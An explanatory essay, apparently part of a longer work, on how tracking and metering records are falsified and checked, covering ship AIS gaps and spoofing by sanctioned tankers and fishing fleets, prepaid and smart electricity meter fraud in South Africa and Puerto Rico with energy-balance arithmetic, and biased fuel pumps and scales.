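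The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to adopt the deal formally. Countries would then have three years to put it into national law, so some buyers may not get the new right until about 2030.

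## Vessels that switch off or falsify their tracking

Like a mileage register, ship tracking keeps copies of the record out of the operator's hands, but it does so continuously. A vessel transmits its position throughout the voyage, and receivers elsewhere store it. The crew can't edit those copies afterwards, but they can stop transmitting or transmit false data.

A vessel that switches off its transponder leaves a gap in its track that anyone who looks can see, while one that broadcasts false positions leaves a complete and plausible track of a voyage that didn't happen. Mint's *A shadow fleet smuggles illicit oil across the high seas* has an example of each from January 2026. Two sanctioned tankers shut off their transponders and met in the Sea of Japan, where one pumped 700,000 barrels of Russian crude into the other. A third tanker was broadcasting a position close to Nigeria when American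 forces boarded it near the Caribbean.

### An open system and a closed one

The automatic identification system (AIS) exists to prevent collisions. Each ship's transponder broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed by radio, and anyone with a receiver can pick up the signal. Satellites now collect these broadcasts worldwide, which has made AIS useful for enforcement as well.

Fisheries authorities require vessel monitoring systems (VMS), which send each vessel's position to a monitoring centre in the country where it is registered (its flag country). Other fishing boats can't receive these positions.

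| | AIS | VMS |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Avoiding collisions | Fisheries control |
| Who receives the data | Anyone in range, including satellites | The flag country, which may share them |
| Who must carry it | Ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, other cargo ships of 500 or more, all passenger ships, and EU fishing vessels over 15 m | In the EU, every fishing vessel, with temporary exemptions for some under 9 m |
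| May the crew switch it off? | Yes, if it endangers the ship or crew | No |

The tonnage limits come from a convention of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. From January 2028, IMO's *Resolution MSC.583(111)* (2026) will let ships carry a newer radio system instead, but they must still keep one or the other running "at all times". The text makes an exception only where international rules protect navigational information.

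Pirates can buy receivers that pick up a ship's AIS signal. Marine Log's *New guidance on AIS use in pirate risk areas* quotes IMO guidelines that let a master switch AIS off if he believes that leaving it on might compromise the ship's safety or security. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2842* (2023) is stricter with fishing vessels. The danger to the crew must be imminent, and the master must report the switch-off and his reason for it, and restart the device once the danger has passed.

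A ship that switches off its tracking in pirate waters may be acting lawfully, or it may be using the threat of piracy as an excuse to hide an illegal transfer of fish or oil. The gap in the tracking record looks the same in both cases.

### Why signals disappear

*Detecting suspicious activities at sea based on anomalies in Automatic Identification Systems* (Ford, Peel and colleagues, 2018) gives three basic reasons for a gap in tracking: too many ships transmitting in one place, poor equipment on the ship or at the receiver, and deliberate disabling. Outside interference with satellite navigation can also cause an honest crew to transmit a wrong position.

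| Cause | What the track looks like | What helps to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor reception | Gaps | Other ships in the area have gaps too |
| Equipment failure | A gap, often with a weak signal before it | Repair records, or a report from the master |
| Outside jamming | Missing or jumping positions | Many ships are affected at the same time |
| Deliberate silence | A gap after a strong signal | Nearby ships still come through clearly |
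| Deliberate false position | No gap | Images or records place the ship elsewhere |

None of these clues is conclusive. A transponder can fail after working perfectly, and a captain can switch one off where reception is already poor.

### Deliberate gaps in the fishing fleet

Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, made the first global estimate of how often fishing crews disable AIS. They started with more than 3.7 billion messages that fishing vessels sent from 2017 to 2019. They excluded gaps in transmission within 50 nautical miles of shore, where crowding and the handover from coastal stations to satellites interrupt signals, and gaps shorter than 12 hours, which can occur because few satellites are overhead. They also excluded areas where satellites typically received ten or fewer positions per vessel per day.

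The model classified a remaining gap as deliberate if satellites had received at least 14 positions from the vessel in the 12 hours before the gap. The reasoning is that a vessel with a strong signal doesn't usually vanish for half a day in an area with good reception, but this rule would also classify a sudden breakdown as deliberate.

The researchers checked the rule against labelled examples from another satellite company. Of the gaps it flagged, 86% were deliberate, and it wrongly flagged 3.72% of the innocent ones. They had chosen the rule by a score, F₀.₅, that penalises false accusations more than missed cases. If *P* is the share of flagged gaps that were deliberate and *R* is the share of deliberate gaps that the rule flagged, then:

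F₀.₅ = 1.25 × *P* × *R* / (0.25 × *P* + *R*)

The published score was 0.739. With precision *P* at 0.86, that implies a recall *R* of about 0.47, so the rule missed roughly half of the deliberate gaps in the test. Favoring precision over recall is sensible for a study that names fleets and flags, but the missed gaps bias its totals downward.

The model found 55,368 suspected disabling events, and more than 40% of the fishing vessels in the study area had at least one. The events hid 6.0% of the vessels' time at sea, or more than 4.9 million hours. The share falls to 3.2% if no more than two weeks of any single gap is counted. Tuna purse seiners, which surround schools of fish with a net, had the largest share of hidden time of any vessel type, at 11–21%.

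The locations suggest several motives. The waters just outside Argentina's exclusive economic zone, where Argentina controls the fishing, accounted for 16% of the hidden hours. One vessel, the *Oyang 77*, disabled its AIS nine times beside this zone before the Argentine coast guard caught it and charged it with fishing illegally inside the zone. Across all vessels, the best predictor of disabling was the presence of refrigerated cargo ships, which can take on catch at sea. These transfers can be legal. In one case, a vessel disabled its AIS to meet a cargo ship but left a transmitter running on its fishing gear, and both ships had permission for the transfer.

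For tuna purse seiners, the strongest predictor of switching off a tracking signal was how close they were to reported pirate attacks. Another hot spot was off Alaska, where US authorities could still follow the trawlers by VMS. Welch and colleagues think those crews were probably hiding good fishing grounds from competitors.

More recent work suggests that accidental gaps are far more common than deliberate ones in some waters. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* attributes 11–16% of unseen fishing activity in that region to deliberate disabling and most of the rest to technical problems such as poor satellite coverage.

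### Finding ships by radar

Gaps in AIS broadcasts can reveal only vessels that broadcast some of the time. To find vessels that never broadcast, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues used satellite radar, which works at night and through cloud (*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, 2024). They analysed images from 2017 to 2021 covering more than 15% of the ocean, mostly coastal waters, where over 75% of industrial activity takes place. Software detected the vessels and estimated each one's length and whether it was a fishing vessel. The researchers compared these detections with 53 billion AIS positions and counted any vessel without a match as not publicly tracked.

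The radar detected an average of about 63,300 vessels at any given moment. Between 72% and 76% of the industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, compared with 21–30% of other vessels, mainly transport and energy ships. The radar detected more than 90% of vessels at least 50 m long but just over 70% of those around 25 m.

Most untracked fishing probably involves vessels that nobody was tracking to begin with, so it isn't evidence that three-quarters of fishing crews switch off their AIS. Many of the vessels didn't have to carry it. Some were probably broadcasting in places where satellites receive AIS poorly, especially in Asia, and some governments restrict the data that coastal stations collect. The 6% in Welch and colleagues' study refers only to time hidden far from shore by vessels that normally broadcast.

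Radar has also found untracked vessels further out. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* (Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues, 2022) estimated that vessels without AIS accounted for about 35% of longline fishing north of Madagascar in late 2019 and January 2020, but only 10% near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands. The three global and regional estimates share an author, David Kroodsma of the non-profit Global Fishing Watch, and use that organisation's data, so they are not fully independent.

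Radar also has gaps. The two satellites together passed over a given stretch of coast about every six days, so a vessel could come and go between images.

### How investigators expose a false track

A false position has to be consistent with everything else known about the ship. The simplest check is whether the ship could have made the reported journey:

implied speed = distance between two positions / time between them

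On 27 August 2026, the Russian tanker *Pirop* appeared both near the Bosporus and about 800 km away along the Turkish coast at the same time, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Evade Drones* (2026). A tanker doing 14 knots (26 km/h) would need about 31 hours to cover that distance, so at least one of the positions was false. The calculation doesn't show which one was false or who sent it.

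MIR Online's *Seen But Not Stopped* (2026) describes subtler signs in the track of the *Monique*, a sanctioned tanker. It left Yantai in China for Singapore in August 2025, normally a trip of two weeks at most, and in March it was still reporting that it was on the way. It also reported its bow as pointing almost due north while it was moving west. This mismatch is weak evidence by itself, because wind and current can push a drifting or anchored ship sideways.

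Satellite images are stronger evidence because they don't rely on anything the ship transmits. An analyst can check the ship's reported position, then look for a vessel of the same size and deck layout at the terminals where it might be loading. Port records can confirm that the reported position was false, for example when a tanker that reported waiting offshore for weeks delivers a full cargo it must have loaded elsewhere.

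The *Skipper*, a very large tanker that American forces seized in December 2025, is a well-documented example. Its AIS signal put it off Guyana, but it was 560 nautical miles away, according to reporter.gr's *Βενεζουέλα*, which relays an analysis by the ship-tracking company Windward. Satellite data revealed weeks of manipulated positions and the secret loading of 1.1 million barrels of sanctioned crude. MIR Online puts the cargo at about 1.8 million barrels. The AIS position was false whichever figure is right, since a ship off Guyana could not have loaded oil at a Venezuelan terminal.

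Because AIS is open, someone can also use it to invent a ship. In November 2026, a supertanker called *Khat Shekan* appeared to cross the American naval blockade line in the Strait of Hormuz. FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026) reports that the monitoring company TankerTrackers declared the signal fake within hours, and that satellite images showed no vessel making the reported movements. The fake ship had no operator to punish, and a false signal using a real ship's name could just as easily incriminate an innocent crew.

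British Marine, a trade association, says AIS is vulnerable to manipulation because its design is open and anyone can buy the equipment. The revised performance standards in IMO's *Resolution MSC.570(109)* (2024) came from an effort to make manipulation harder, but British Marine describes them only as a deterrent.

### Enforcement against the oil trade

Russia, Iran and Venezuela have relied on a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers to sell oil despite sanctions. Estimates of its size depend on the definition, and Mint cites one of 1,470 tankers from TankerTrackers and one of 940 from S&P Global.

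Governments became much more willing to board these ships in late 2025. By the end of January 2026, the United States had seized at least seven tankers off Venezuela, according to MIR Online. It also chased the *Marinera*, formerly the *Bella 1*, across the Atlantic. Croft reports in *Oil blockades, a two week chase and ‘outright piracy’* that the ship disappeared from public tracking after a failed boarding in December and later reappeared. The crew had painted a Russian flag on its side. The United States seized it anyway, under a warrant concerning its part in the Iranian oil trade.

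European governments have mainly used suspected false flags as grounds for stopping these ships. On 20 March 2026, the French navy stopped the *Deyna*, which had sailed from Murmansk and whose AIS showed it bound for the Suez Canal. The Maritime Executive's *French Navy Stops Sanctioned Shadow Fleet Tanker Sailing Under False Flag* (2026) reports that the ship's claimed registration was in Mozambique, while a shipping database listed Tonga. Belgium and Sweden also stopped ships that month over suspected false flags.

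In these cases, tracking data helped the authorities find or follow a ship, but the reported legal grounds were sanctions or a false flag, not a gap in AIS. Those grounds limit which ships the authorities can act against. *Russia's secret oil ships* (Singh, 2026) cites an estimate that ships under false flags carried 13% of Russia's crude in the first nine months of 2025. Operators can also register ships openly in Russia, which removes the argument that the ships have no nationality. More than 80 vessels were registered there between July and September 2026, according to *Russian 'Dark Fleet' Exploits AIS to Evade Sanctions* (FleetLeaks, 2026).

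Authorities that stop a tanker still have to decide what to do with it. British marines boarded the *Smyrtos* in the English Channel on 14 June 2026 (The Maritime Executive, *Britain Seizes its First Shadow Fleet Tanker*, 2026). More than five months later, it was still anchored off southern England with over 113,000 tonnes of oil aboard (Schuler, *UK-Seized Shadow Fleet Tanker Still Laden With Russian Oil Five Months*, 2026). EU naval forces boarded another sanctioned tanker in the Arabian Sea and confirmed that it had no nationality, but released it (gCaptain, *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding*, 2026).

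### The EU's fisheries rules

The EU has more control over its own fishing fleet. Its new regulation has been in force since 9 January 2024, according to Agence Europe's *New rules for monitoring fishing operations came into force on 9 January*, though many of its duties start later. The regulation extends VMS to all EU fishing vessels. Until the end of 2029, countries may exempt boats under 9 m that make day trips close to shore and meet other conditions.

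The monitoring centre must be able to request a vessel's position at any time, without waiting for the next scheduled report. Boats under 12 m may carry a portable device, which must store positions while out of range and send them once it reconnects. This helps protect honest crews, because the stored positions later fill a gap caused by poor reception.

Tracking shows where a vessel went but not what its crew did with the fish. EU vessels of 18 m or more will need cameras if they pose a high risk of breaking the ban on throwing unwanted catch overboard. According to WeAreAquaculture's *Revamped EU fisheries control promises full traceability*, the deadline is four years after the rules took effect, which means January 2028. To protect the crew's privacy, the cameras may film only the gear and the areas where the crew handles or could discard fish. Authorities can't stream the footage live,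 and they must anonymise anyone identifiable in it.

These rules amend the European Union's *Control Regulation*, which lists falsifying electronic data as a serious infringement. That would seem to include sending a fabricated position to the monitoring centre.

### When a gap should count as an offence

Punishing every AIS gap would catch many innocent crews, and so would punishing only the gaps flagged by Welch and colleagues' rule. Suppose a region has 1,000 long gaps, of which 100 are deliberate (invented figures). With the error rates above, the rule would flag about 47 of the deliberate gaps and 33 of the 900 innocent ones, so about four in ten of the accused crews would have done nothing wrong. The rule is accurate enough for deciding where to send a patrol boat, but not for convicting anyone.

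The safety objection to banning crews from switching off AIS is that they would have to broadcast their position to pirates. War has made this more pressing, since FleetLeaks reports that Russian tankers falsify positions to avoid Ukrainian drones as well as sanctions. But a crew can switch off AIS and still report through a closed system such as VMS. Pirates and rival fishing boats can't receive VMS, so the two best excuses for switching off AIS don't apply to it. Closed reporting works only if the government receiving the data wants to enforce the rules, however. Coastal countries often can't see the VMS data of foreign fleets, and Russia has little reason to expose tankers that carry its own oil.

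Penalizing gaps in AIS data would also be unfair, because only vessels that carry AIS can have gaps. Wealthier countries' fleets use AIS more, so the penalty would fall on them and miss vessels that never broadcast. It could even encourage owners to do without AIS where the law allows. Requiring more vessels to carry trackers, as the EU is doing, is a better answer than excusing vessels that deliberately switch AIS off.

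The EU's rule for AIS on fishing vessels gets the balance about right. A master may switch the device off in an emergency but must report it, so the clearest offence is an unreported switch-off. He knows whether he switched it off, but may not know that a satellite has stopped receiving its signal. Some masters will invent an emergency, but inspectors can check a written reason against piracy reports and the ship's later movements.

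A gap alone justifies a penalty when the system is closed, reception is normally good, the master has reported nothing, and the vessel doesn't answer a request for its position. Even then, the master should escape the penalty if he proves that the equipment failed. Repeated gaps make that explanation harder to believe, and nine breakdowns at the edge of Argentina's waters could not all be bad luck.

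Broadcasting a false position deserves less tolerance than switching off the signal, because the piracy exception allows a master to stop broadcasting but not to mislead nearby ships about where he is. However, it is hard to prove who sent a false signal, as in the case of the *Khat Shekan*.

For vessel monitoring systems (VMS), the EU regulation leaves the European Commission to write the detailed rules on what happens when a device fails or a vessel's data stop arriving.

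## Electricity theft through meters and how energy balancing finds it

Electricity theft leaves evidence outside the meter, much as radar can still detect a ship whose crew has stopped transmitting. The utility can measure how much power it sends down a line, whatever the customers' meters show.

The simplest way to steal electricity is to bypass the meter by wiring a path around it, so that some or all of the electricity never passes through it. The meter still correctly records what does pass through, so testing it would not reveal the theft, just as testing a certified cash register would not reveal a sale that a waiter never keyed in.

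Slowing or stopping the meter, for example with a magnet, makes it undercount the electricity passing through it. Altering its settings also makes it undercount, but through its software. Forged credit works only on prepaid meters, which cut the supply when the customer's credit runs out. The meter still counts every unit correctly, but the utility was never paid for the forged credit.

Two comparisons separate forged credit from the other frauds:

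| Fraud | What the meter records | Delivered vs metered | Metered vs paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | True but incomplete | Gap | No gap |
| Slowed or stopped meter | Too little | Gap | No gap |
| Altered settings | Too little | Gap | No gap |
| Forged credit | True and complete | No gap | Gap |

Many prepaid meters can't send their readings to the utility. The utility then knows only how much electricity it delivered and how much customers paid for, so it can't tell a bypassed meter from forged credit without visiting the house.

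### Credit as a 20-digit number

Nelson Mandela promised to electrify South Africa's townships, where many houses were informally built and had no address for bills. Prepayment solved that problem. Ross Anderson consulted on the project, which led to the Standard Transfer Specification (STS). According to his *Monitoring and Metering*, 68 million meters in 98 countries used the standard by December 2019.

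The customer buys a token, usually a 20-digit number, from a shop, a cash machine or a phone service and enters it into the meter. The number is an encrypted instruction, such as an order for meter 12345 to dispense 50 kWh. Each meter has its own key, so a token works only in the meter it was issued for. Each token also carries an identifier, so the meter can reject one that has already been used.

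In the early years, each neighbourhood had a vending machine, usually in a local shop. The machine didn't need a list of every meter's key, because it could calculate them:

meter key = encrypt(meter number) under the vending key

Anyone who controlled the machine could therefore create valid credit for every meter in the neighbourhood.

### Voltage dips and stolen vending machines

Most of the serious meter failures in South Africa did not involve breaking the encryption. In one make of meter, a fall in the mains voltage from 220 to 180 volts set the credit to its maximum. Children in Soweto noticed and began causing voltage dips on purpose, which credited every meter in the neighbourhood. The company responsible had to remove and reprogram 100,000 meters and almost went bankrupt. Nobody had tested the meters at low voltage, because the specification followed the standards of richer countries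 and didn't require it.

When lightning destroyed a meter, the customer received a refund for whatever credit they said they had lost, so some customers damaged their meters to imitate lightning. One make gave unlimited credit if a certain part of its circuitry failed, which gave customers even more reason to damage it. A meter that cut the supply when it failed would have removed this incentive, but it would also have cut off honest households when lightning destroyed their meters.

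Other faults were in the software. One model stored credit as money, and vending staff discovered that they could set the price of electricity so low that the credit hardly ever ran out. Another stored only the last token's serial number, so it could not detect when a customer reused an older token.

Thieves also stole vending machines and sold tokens in competition with the utility. The tokens these "ghost vendors" sold were cryptographically genuine, so meters accepted them. To stop a ghost vendor, the utility generally had to change the keys in all the local meters.

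The designers responded by storing a credit balance in each vending machine's security chip. Every sale reduced the balance, and the operating company topped it up only after the shop had banked the cash, so a stolen machine could sell only what remained. From 2007, a central server holding all the vending keys began issuing tokens online. It came to serve seven million customers directly, along with about 10,000 online sales points. Anderson's main lesson from these years was to design systems so that fraud can't grow to a large scale, which he took to mean centralising them.

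### The day the counter ran out

The STS identifier counts time in minutes, and Green Building Africa's *All prepayment meters in South Africa based on STS technology will stop* gives its starting point as 1993. The range works out as that of a 24-bit counter:

2²⁴ minutes = 16,777,216 minutes ≈ 31.9 years

The count, which began at the start of 1993, ran out on the evening of 24 November 2024. Utilities had to reset the counter in every meter before then, or the meter would stop accepting new credit. They also had to change each meter's key, because the meter could otherwise have accepted tokens that customers had already used. Industrial News' *D-day for prepay meter TID rollover* explains that the new key makes the meter reject those tokens.

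South Africa had about 12 million STS meters, according to Parliament of South Africa's *COGTA committee concerned about looming deadline*. Eskom, the state-owned power company, was responsible for more than half of them. Because of the rollover, Eskom had to account for each of its meters, including those of "zero buyers", its term for customers who have stopped buying credit. BusinessTech's *What happens if you miss Eskom’s new prepaid meter deadline* describes zero buyers as people who buy from ghost vendors or have bypassed or tampered with their meters.

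Shortly after the deadline, Eskom (2024) reported that about 5.5 million of its 7.25 million prepaid customers were buying credit under the new keys, including around 400,000 former zero buyers. That left 1.7 million zero buyers, down from an average of 2.1 million over the previous year. Eskom's *Annual Financial Statements 2025* (2025) puts the original number at about 2.2 million and reports that the company had cut it by almost 900,000 by the end of March 2025.

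About three in ten prepaid customers were therefore buying nothing. Not all of them were necessarily stealing, because an empty house doesn't buy electricity either. The fall in numbers is also an imperfect measure of success, because a household that buys one small token stops being a zero buyer even if it still bypasses the meter for most of its consumption. Eskom paid staff a production bonus that depended partly on reducing the number of zero buyers, which gave employees a reason to count such households as recovered.

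Changing the meters' keys affected some kinds of theft much more than others. Ghost vendors' old keys no longer worked, so their customers had to find another source of credit or another way to cheat. A household that had fully bypassed its meter still had power without entering a token, and had little reason to come forward except fear of a fine. Bypassed meters probably made up a larger share of the 1.7 million remaining after the deadline than of the original 2.1 million.

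### The breach of the central vending system

While Eskom was preparing to shut out the ghost vendors, people with access to its online vending system were using it to generate illegal tokens in bulk. Eskom disclosed this in December 2024. MyBroadband's *Eskom prepaid electricity system breached* reports that Eskom suspected some of its own staff and that the system dated from 2008.

A forensic investigation commissioned by Eskom found that someone had misused privileged access, according to BusinessTech's *Eskom’s massive prepaid blunder* (2025). The Auditor-General's audit identified weak access controls, inadequate backups and a lack of available data logs. Eskom could not work out how many illegal tokens existed, and finding out whether customers had used them required inspecting meters by hand.

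The rollover did not clearly solve the problem either. The new keys should have stopped tokens made for the old ones from working, but Eskom could not determine how many illegal tokens remained compatible with its meters. *The enemy within* (Business Day, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Eskom was still looking for ways to block 600 kWh tokens the fraudsters had already generated. *Eskom’s R30bn profit can’t outrun R6bn electricity theft* (Mawson, 2026) reports that the company expected these tokens to keep causing losses.

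Eskom says it has stopped the fraud at its source. In September 2025 it described the breach as largely resolved (Mawson's *Eskom makes gains in containing electricity breach* (2025)). In January 2026 it said there had been no new breaches, it had dismissed implicated employees, and vending fraud was down to "very low levels" (SAnews' *'No new breaches' on Eskom vending system* (2026)). The evidence for this improvement comes only from Eskom, which was still replacing the vending system and could not count the tokens already in circulation.

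The breach weakens the case for centralisation but does not overturn it. A stolen vending machine could create credit for one neighbourhood, whereas dishonest staff with access to the central server could potentially create it for all of Eskom's customers. But BusinessTech's *Major corruption scandal hits Eskom* reports that the fraudsters used outdated offline vending units as well as the central system, so keeping more of those units would have given them more opportunities.

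Anderson's advice should also include limiting what the people running the centre can do and recording what they do. The old machines' credit balance tied the number of tokens to the cash in the bank. A similar limit on the central server, controlled by someone other than its administrators, would have made bulk forgery much harder. A numbered log that the administrators couldn't delete would at least have shown how many tokens they had made. Certified cash registers already keep this kind of record for sales as small as a meal.

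Forged credit is easier to trace when information travels back from the meter. In Britain in 2010, fraudsters dressed as power company workers went door to door selling cheap credit for prepaid meters, which customers loaded from an electronic key. Schneier on Security's *Prepaid Electricity Meter Fraud* (2010) explains that the fraud came to light when the customer next topped up the key legitimately. By then the sellers had left, and the customer faced a bill. Some sellers threatened customers that if they went back to an official shop, they would have to pay for the illegal energy too.

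### What smart meters can and can't detect

Smart meters send their readings to the utility without anyone visiting the house, and most can also receive commands. The Italian utility ENEL began installing them in 2001, mainly because of electricity theft in the south, where gangsters threatened staff who went to disconnect customers who hadn't paid. The new meters let ENEL switch those customers to prepayment remotely.

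Remote reading helps a utility spot fraud. The utility can compare a household's consumption with its past consumption, receive a warning if the meter detects tampering, and check the tokens a customer has entered against those it sold. Mawson reports that Eskom uses connected meters to identify illegal tokens. But a smart meter can't measure electricity that goes around it. If a household bypasses the meter only for its water heater, its readings will look like those of a small, thrifty household.

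An altered smart meter is also harder to notice by eye, because the utility no longer sends someone to read it. In 2009 a utility in Puerto Rico asked the FBI for help with widespread theft that it linked to its smart meters. The FBI described its findings in a confidential bulletin in May 2010, which Krebs on Security (2012) later made public. Krebs inferred that the utility was the Puerto Rico Electric Power Authority, which did not comment.

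The FBI believed that former employees of the meter's manufacturer and employees of the utility were taking money to change how the meter recorded consumption. They changed its settings through a port intended for technicians, so there was no physical damage, such as a broken seal, to give them away. Security consultants told Krebs that some smart meters sent the code protecting these settings unencrypted between their own components.

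Some customers instead used a strong magnet to stop the meter from measuring at night, when the air conditioning was on, and removed it during the day, when a technician might come. Either method typically cut the bill by 50–75%. The meter still reported some consumption, so it appeared to be working normally.

In a spot check, the utility found that about 10% of meters had false settings or other alterations. That figure would be too high if staff chose suspicious addresses, or too low if they missed people who used magnets only at night.

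The FBI also estimated that the losses could reach $400 million a year, which looks high. If the 10% were average customers who cut their bills by 50–75%, the utility would lose 5–7.5% of what it should have billed. A loss of $400 million would then mean it should have billed $5.3–8 billion, or more than $1,400 a year for each of the island's roughly 3.7 million people. Either heavy users such as businesses did much of the cheating, or $400 million is best treated as an upper limit.

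### An energy balance for 30 homes

Energy balancing is a form of reconciliation. The utility puts its own meter on a feeder, the line that supplies a group of homes, and compares its reading with the total for the homes:

unexplained energy = energy delivered − energy metered − expected line loss

The expected loss is there because wires and transformers turn some electricity into heat. Suppose a feeder delivers 10,000 kWh to 30 homes in a month, their meters record 8,900 kWh, and engineers expect to lose 4%, or 400 kWh. The unexplained energy is:

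10,000 − 8,900 − 400 = 700 kWh

Energy balancing detects bypassed meters, slowed meters and altered settings because the stolen electricity still passes through the feeder meter. Forged credit on smart prepaid meters leaves no gap between the feeder reading and the total of the home readings, so the utility has to compare the home readings with token sales instead.

The calculation can't show who, if anyone, is stealing, because many situations produce the same 700 kWh gap. If people in the 30 homes used all of it, their true consumption was 9,600 kWh, an average of 320 kWh per home. Two average homes that bypassed their meters completely would account for 640 kWh, most of the gap. One home running several air conditioners around the meter could account for all of it. So could meters that read about 7% too low in all 30 homes, with no theft, or someone outside the group who had tapped the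 line. If two of the 30 households are stealing, an inspector who accuses one at random has a 14 in 15 chance of choosing an innocent household.

Measurement error makes the size of the gap uncertain as well. Suppose the feeder meter could be wrong by 1%, or 100 kWh, and each home's meter by 2% (both figures are invented). If the homes' errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the typical error in the total is only:

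2% × 8,900 / √30 ≈ 32 kWh

If all 30 meters are the same faulty model, their errors add up to 178 kWh instead. With the feeder meter's error included, the true gap could be as small as 422 kWh, which would still be worth investigating.

The expected loss may be the less reliable figure. Losses in a wire rise with the square of the current. If the homes use the same amount of electricity in half the hours, the current doubles and the wire loses energy four times as fast for half as long, so the total loss doubles. An engineer who assumed steady consumption would expect a loss of 400 kWh when an evening peak causes 800, and more than half of the unexplained energy would be heat from the wire.

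Wrong reading dates can create an even larger false gap. Suppose the feeder reading covers 30 days, but the meter reader visited the homes two days early and wrote down the official date. The 8,900 kWh then covers only 28 days, or about 318 kWh a day. The two missing days account for 636 kWh, nearly the whole gap, without any theft. If the next reading is on time, the error reverses, so a gap that persists for several months is better evidence of theft than a gap in a single month.

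When a utility has only token sales data, advance purchases can also distort the balance. A family that stocks up on credit in December and uses it in January appears to be stealing in January. *Monitoring and Metering* warns about both hoarded tokens and meter readings with false dates, and recommends using the balance as a source of leads for investigators and a check on the books.

Smart meters improve the balance considerably because they can all be read at the same moment as the feeder meter. Hourly readings also help investigators choose which house to visit. If the gap between the feeder reading and the total of the household readings opens whenever one home's recorded consumption drops, and closes when it rises again, that home is a sensible place to start. Inspectors still need to find the bypass, since the family may have gone out just as a neighbour started stealing.

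### Did smart meters reduce theft in South Africa?

Eskom uses the same arithmetic to estimate theft across its whole network. It subtracts the electricity it sold from the electricity it produced, then subtracts the technical losses, which engineers calculate from the resistance of its lines and equipment. It attributes the rest to non-technical losses, mainly theft. In the financial year to March 2025 these came to 14,881 GWh, or 7.55% of the total.

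The estimate depends heavily on the technical losses, which Eskom put at 2.86%. If they were 3.86%, the estimate of theft would fall by about 13%. The remainder would also include losses from faulty meters and billing mistakes. The national balance is even less useful than a feeder's for identifying who is responsible, and Eskom reported seven arrests over these losses that year.

Supporters of smart meters expected them to make a large difference. Greentech Media's *FBI Finds Smart Meter Hacking Surprisingly Easy* reported the Puerto Rico case but predicted that two-way meters would greatly reduce theft for most utilities. Eskom's annual figures offer a before-and-after comparison, though a poor one:

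| Year to March | Smart meters installed | Estimated non-technical losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Before the 2025 installations | 13,924 GWh |
| 2025 | 800,000 | 14,881 GWh |
| 2026 | About 610,000 | 13,100 GWh |

*The R45-billion missing from Eskom's income statement* (McLeod, 2026) gives the 2026 loss. The number of meters comes from Mawson, who reports that Eskom fell almost 190,000 short of its target of 800,000. Losses rose by 7% in the first year of the comparison and fell by 12% in the second.

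Neither change can be credited to smart meters. Eskom raised its prices by 12.7% in April 2024, which made theft more rewarding. It also had far fewer power cuts that year, so people already stealing electricity could take it for more hours. The token rollover and repairs to the vending system may explain part of the later fall.

The 2026 improvement may also be partly due to accounting. Total losses on the distribution network rose slightly, from 10.42% to 10.54% of the electricity supplied, while the estimate of theft fell. Eskom must therefore have attributed a larger share of the total to technical losses, either because the lines lost more or because it changed its estimate.

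McLeod values the year's theft at R29 billion and Mawson at R6.6 billion. McLeod's figure is the revenue Eskom never billed, at a little over R2 per kWh. Mawson's follows Eskom's practice of counting only what it spends on coal, water and environmental levies to generate the stolen electricity, about R0.50 per kWh. Both measures are reasonable, but R29 billion overstates what Eskom could collect, because people who had to pay would use less.

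Comparing areas with and without smart meters would be misleading too. Installation teams have faced intimidation and violence, so the meters may go first to places where people are more willing to pay. Eskom sometimes cuts power to areas with many bypassed meters and overloaded equipment, but exempts them from these cuts once it has installed smart meters. Those areas then have electricity for more hours, so the amount stolen could rise even if fewer households were stealing.

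A fairer test would put feeder meters in many similar neighbourhoods and install smart meters in them in a random order. It would compare the share of electricity unaccounted for in neighbourhoods that already had smart meters with the share in those still waiting. The feeder meters would need to be installed first, because a utility that measures theft only through its new household meters has nothing to compare their readings with.

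## Taxi meters, fuel pumps and scales that favour their owners

When a taxi driver, petrol station or shop rigs an instrument, the victim is usually present, unlike the utility cheated by a household that slows its electricity meter. A biased instrument measures every transaction, but with an error that favours its owner. For example, a pump that delivers 9.4 litres and displays 10 leaves a complete record of the sale in which only the quantity is wrong.

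Wear also causes errors, and because no instrument is exact, the law permits a small error, called the tolerance. A single reading can't show whether an error comes from wear or fraud. Across many pumps, honest errors should fall on both sides of zero, unless some part tends to wear in one direction, while fraudulent errors all fall on one side.

Comparing the error at different weights or volumes can also help identify its cause. Suppose a shop scale shows 1.02 kg when an inspector puts a certified 1 kg weight on it. The scale may be adding 2% to everything, in which case it would show 5.10 kg for a 5 kg weight, or it may be adding a fixed 20 g, in which case it would show 5.02 kg. The fixed 20 g may only be the weight of a tray that somebody forgot to subtract, but it adds 10% to the price of 200 g of ham.

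### Half a percent, inside the tolerance

The hard case is a pump that its owner has deliberately set near the edge of the tolerance. India allowed fuel pumps an error of 0.6%, or 30 ml in a five-litre test, according to *U.P. Petroleum Traders' Association Vs Union of India*. The authorities argued in that case that the allowance was only for small variations that develop with use. A dealer who sets his pump to deliver 25 ml (0.5%) too little in every five litres is abusing the allowance, but the pump still passes.

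The Week puts an Indian pump's average sales at about 10,000 litres a day, or 3.65 million litres a year. A 0.5% shortfall on those sales is:

3,650,000 × 0.005 = 18,250 litres a year

At an invented price of €1.70 a litre, the dealer collects about €31,000 a year for fuel he never delivers. A customer who buys 50 litres loses a quarter of a litre, worth about 43 cents.

Testing one nozzle can't show whether the dealer set it to deliver short on purpose. If all eight nozzles at a station are short, chance is a poor explanation, because independent honest errors, equally likely in either direction, would produce that result at only one station in 256. A technician may still have adjusted all eight badly. Regulators could remove most of that excuse by requiring technicians to set pumps as close to zero error as they can, and keeping the full tolerance for later drift.

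### Tests, seals and checksums

Legal metrology is the law and inspection of measuring instruments used in trade. Its controls on fuel pumps work much better against a permanent bias than against one that staff can switch off, for instance by remote control.

| Control | Permanent bias | Switchable bias |
|---|---|---|
| Type approval: a laboratory tests the design before the model goes on sale | Misses anything added later | Misses anything added later |
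| Initial verification: an official tests each pump before use | Catches it if it is already there | Misses it if it is off |
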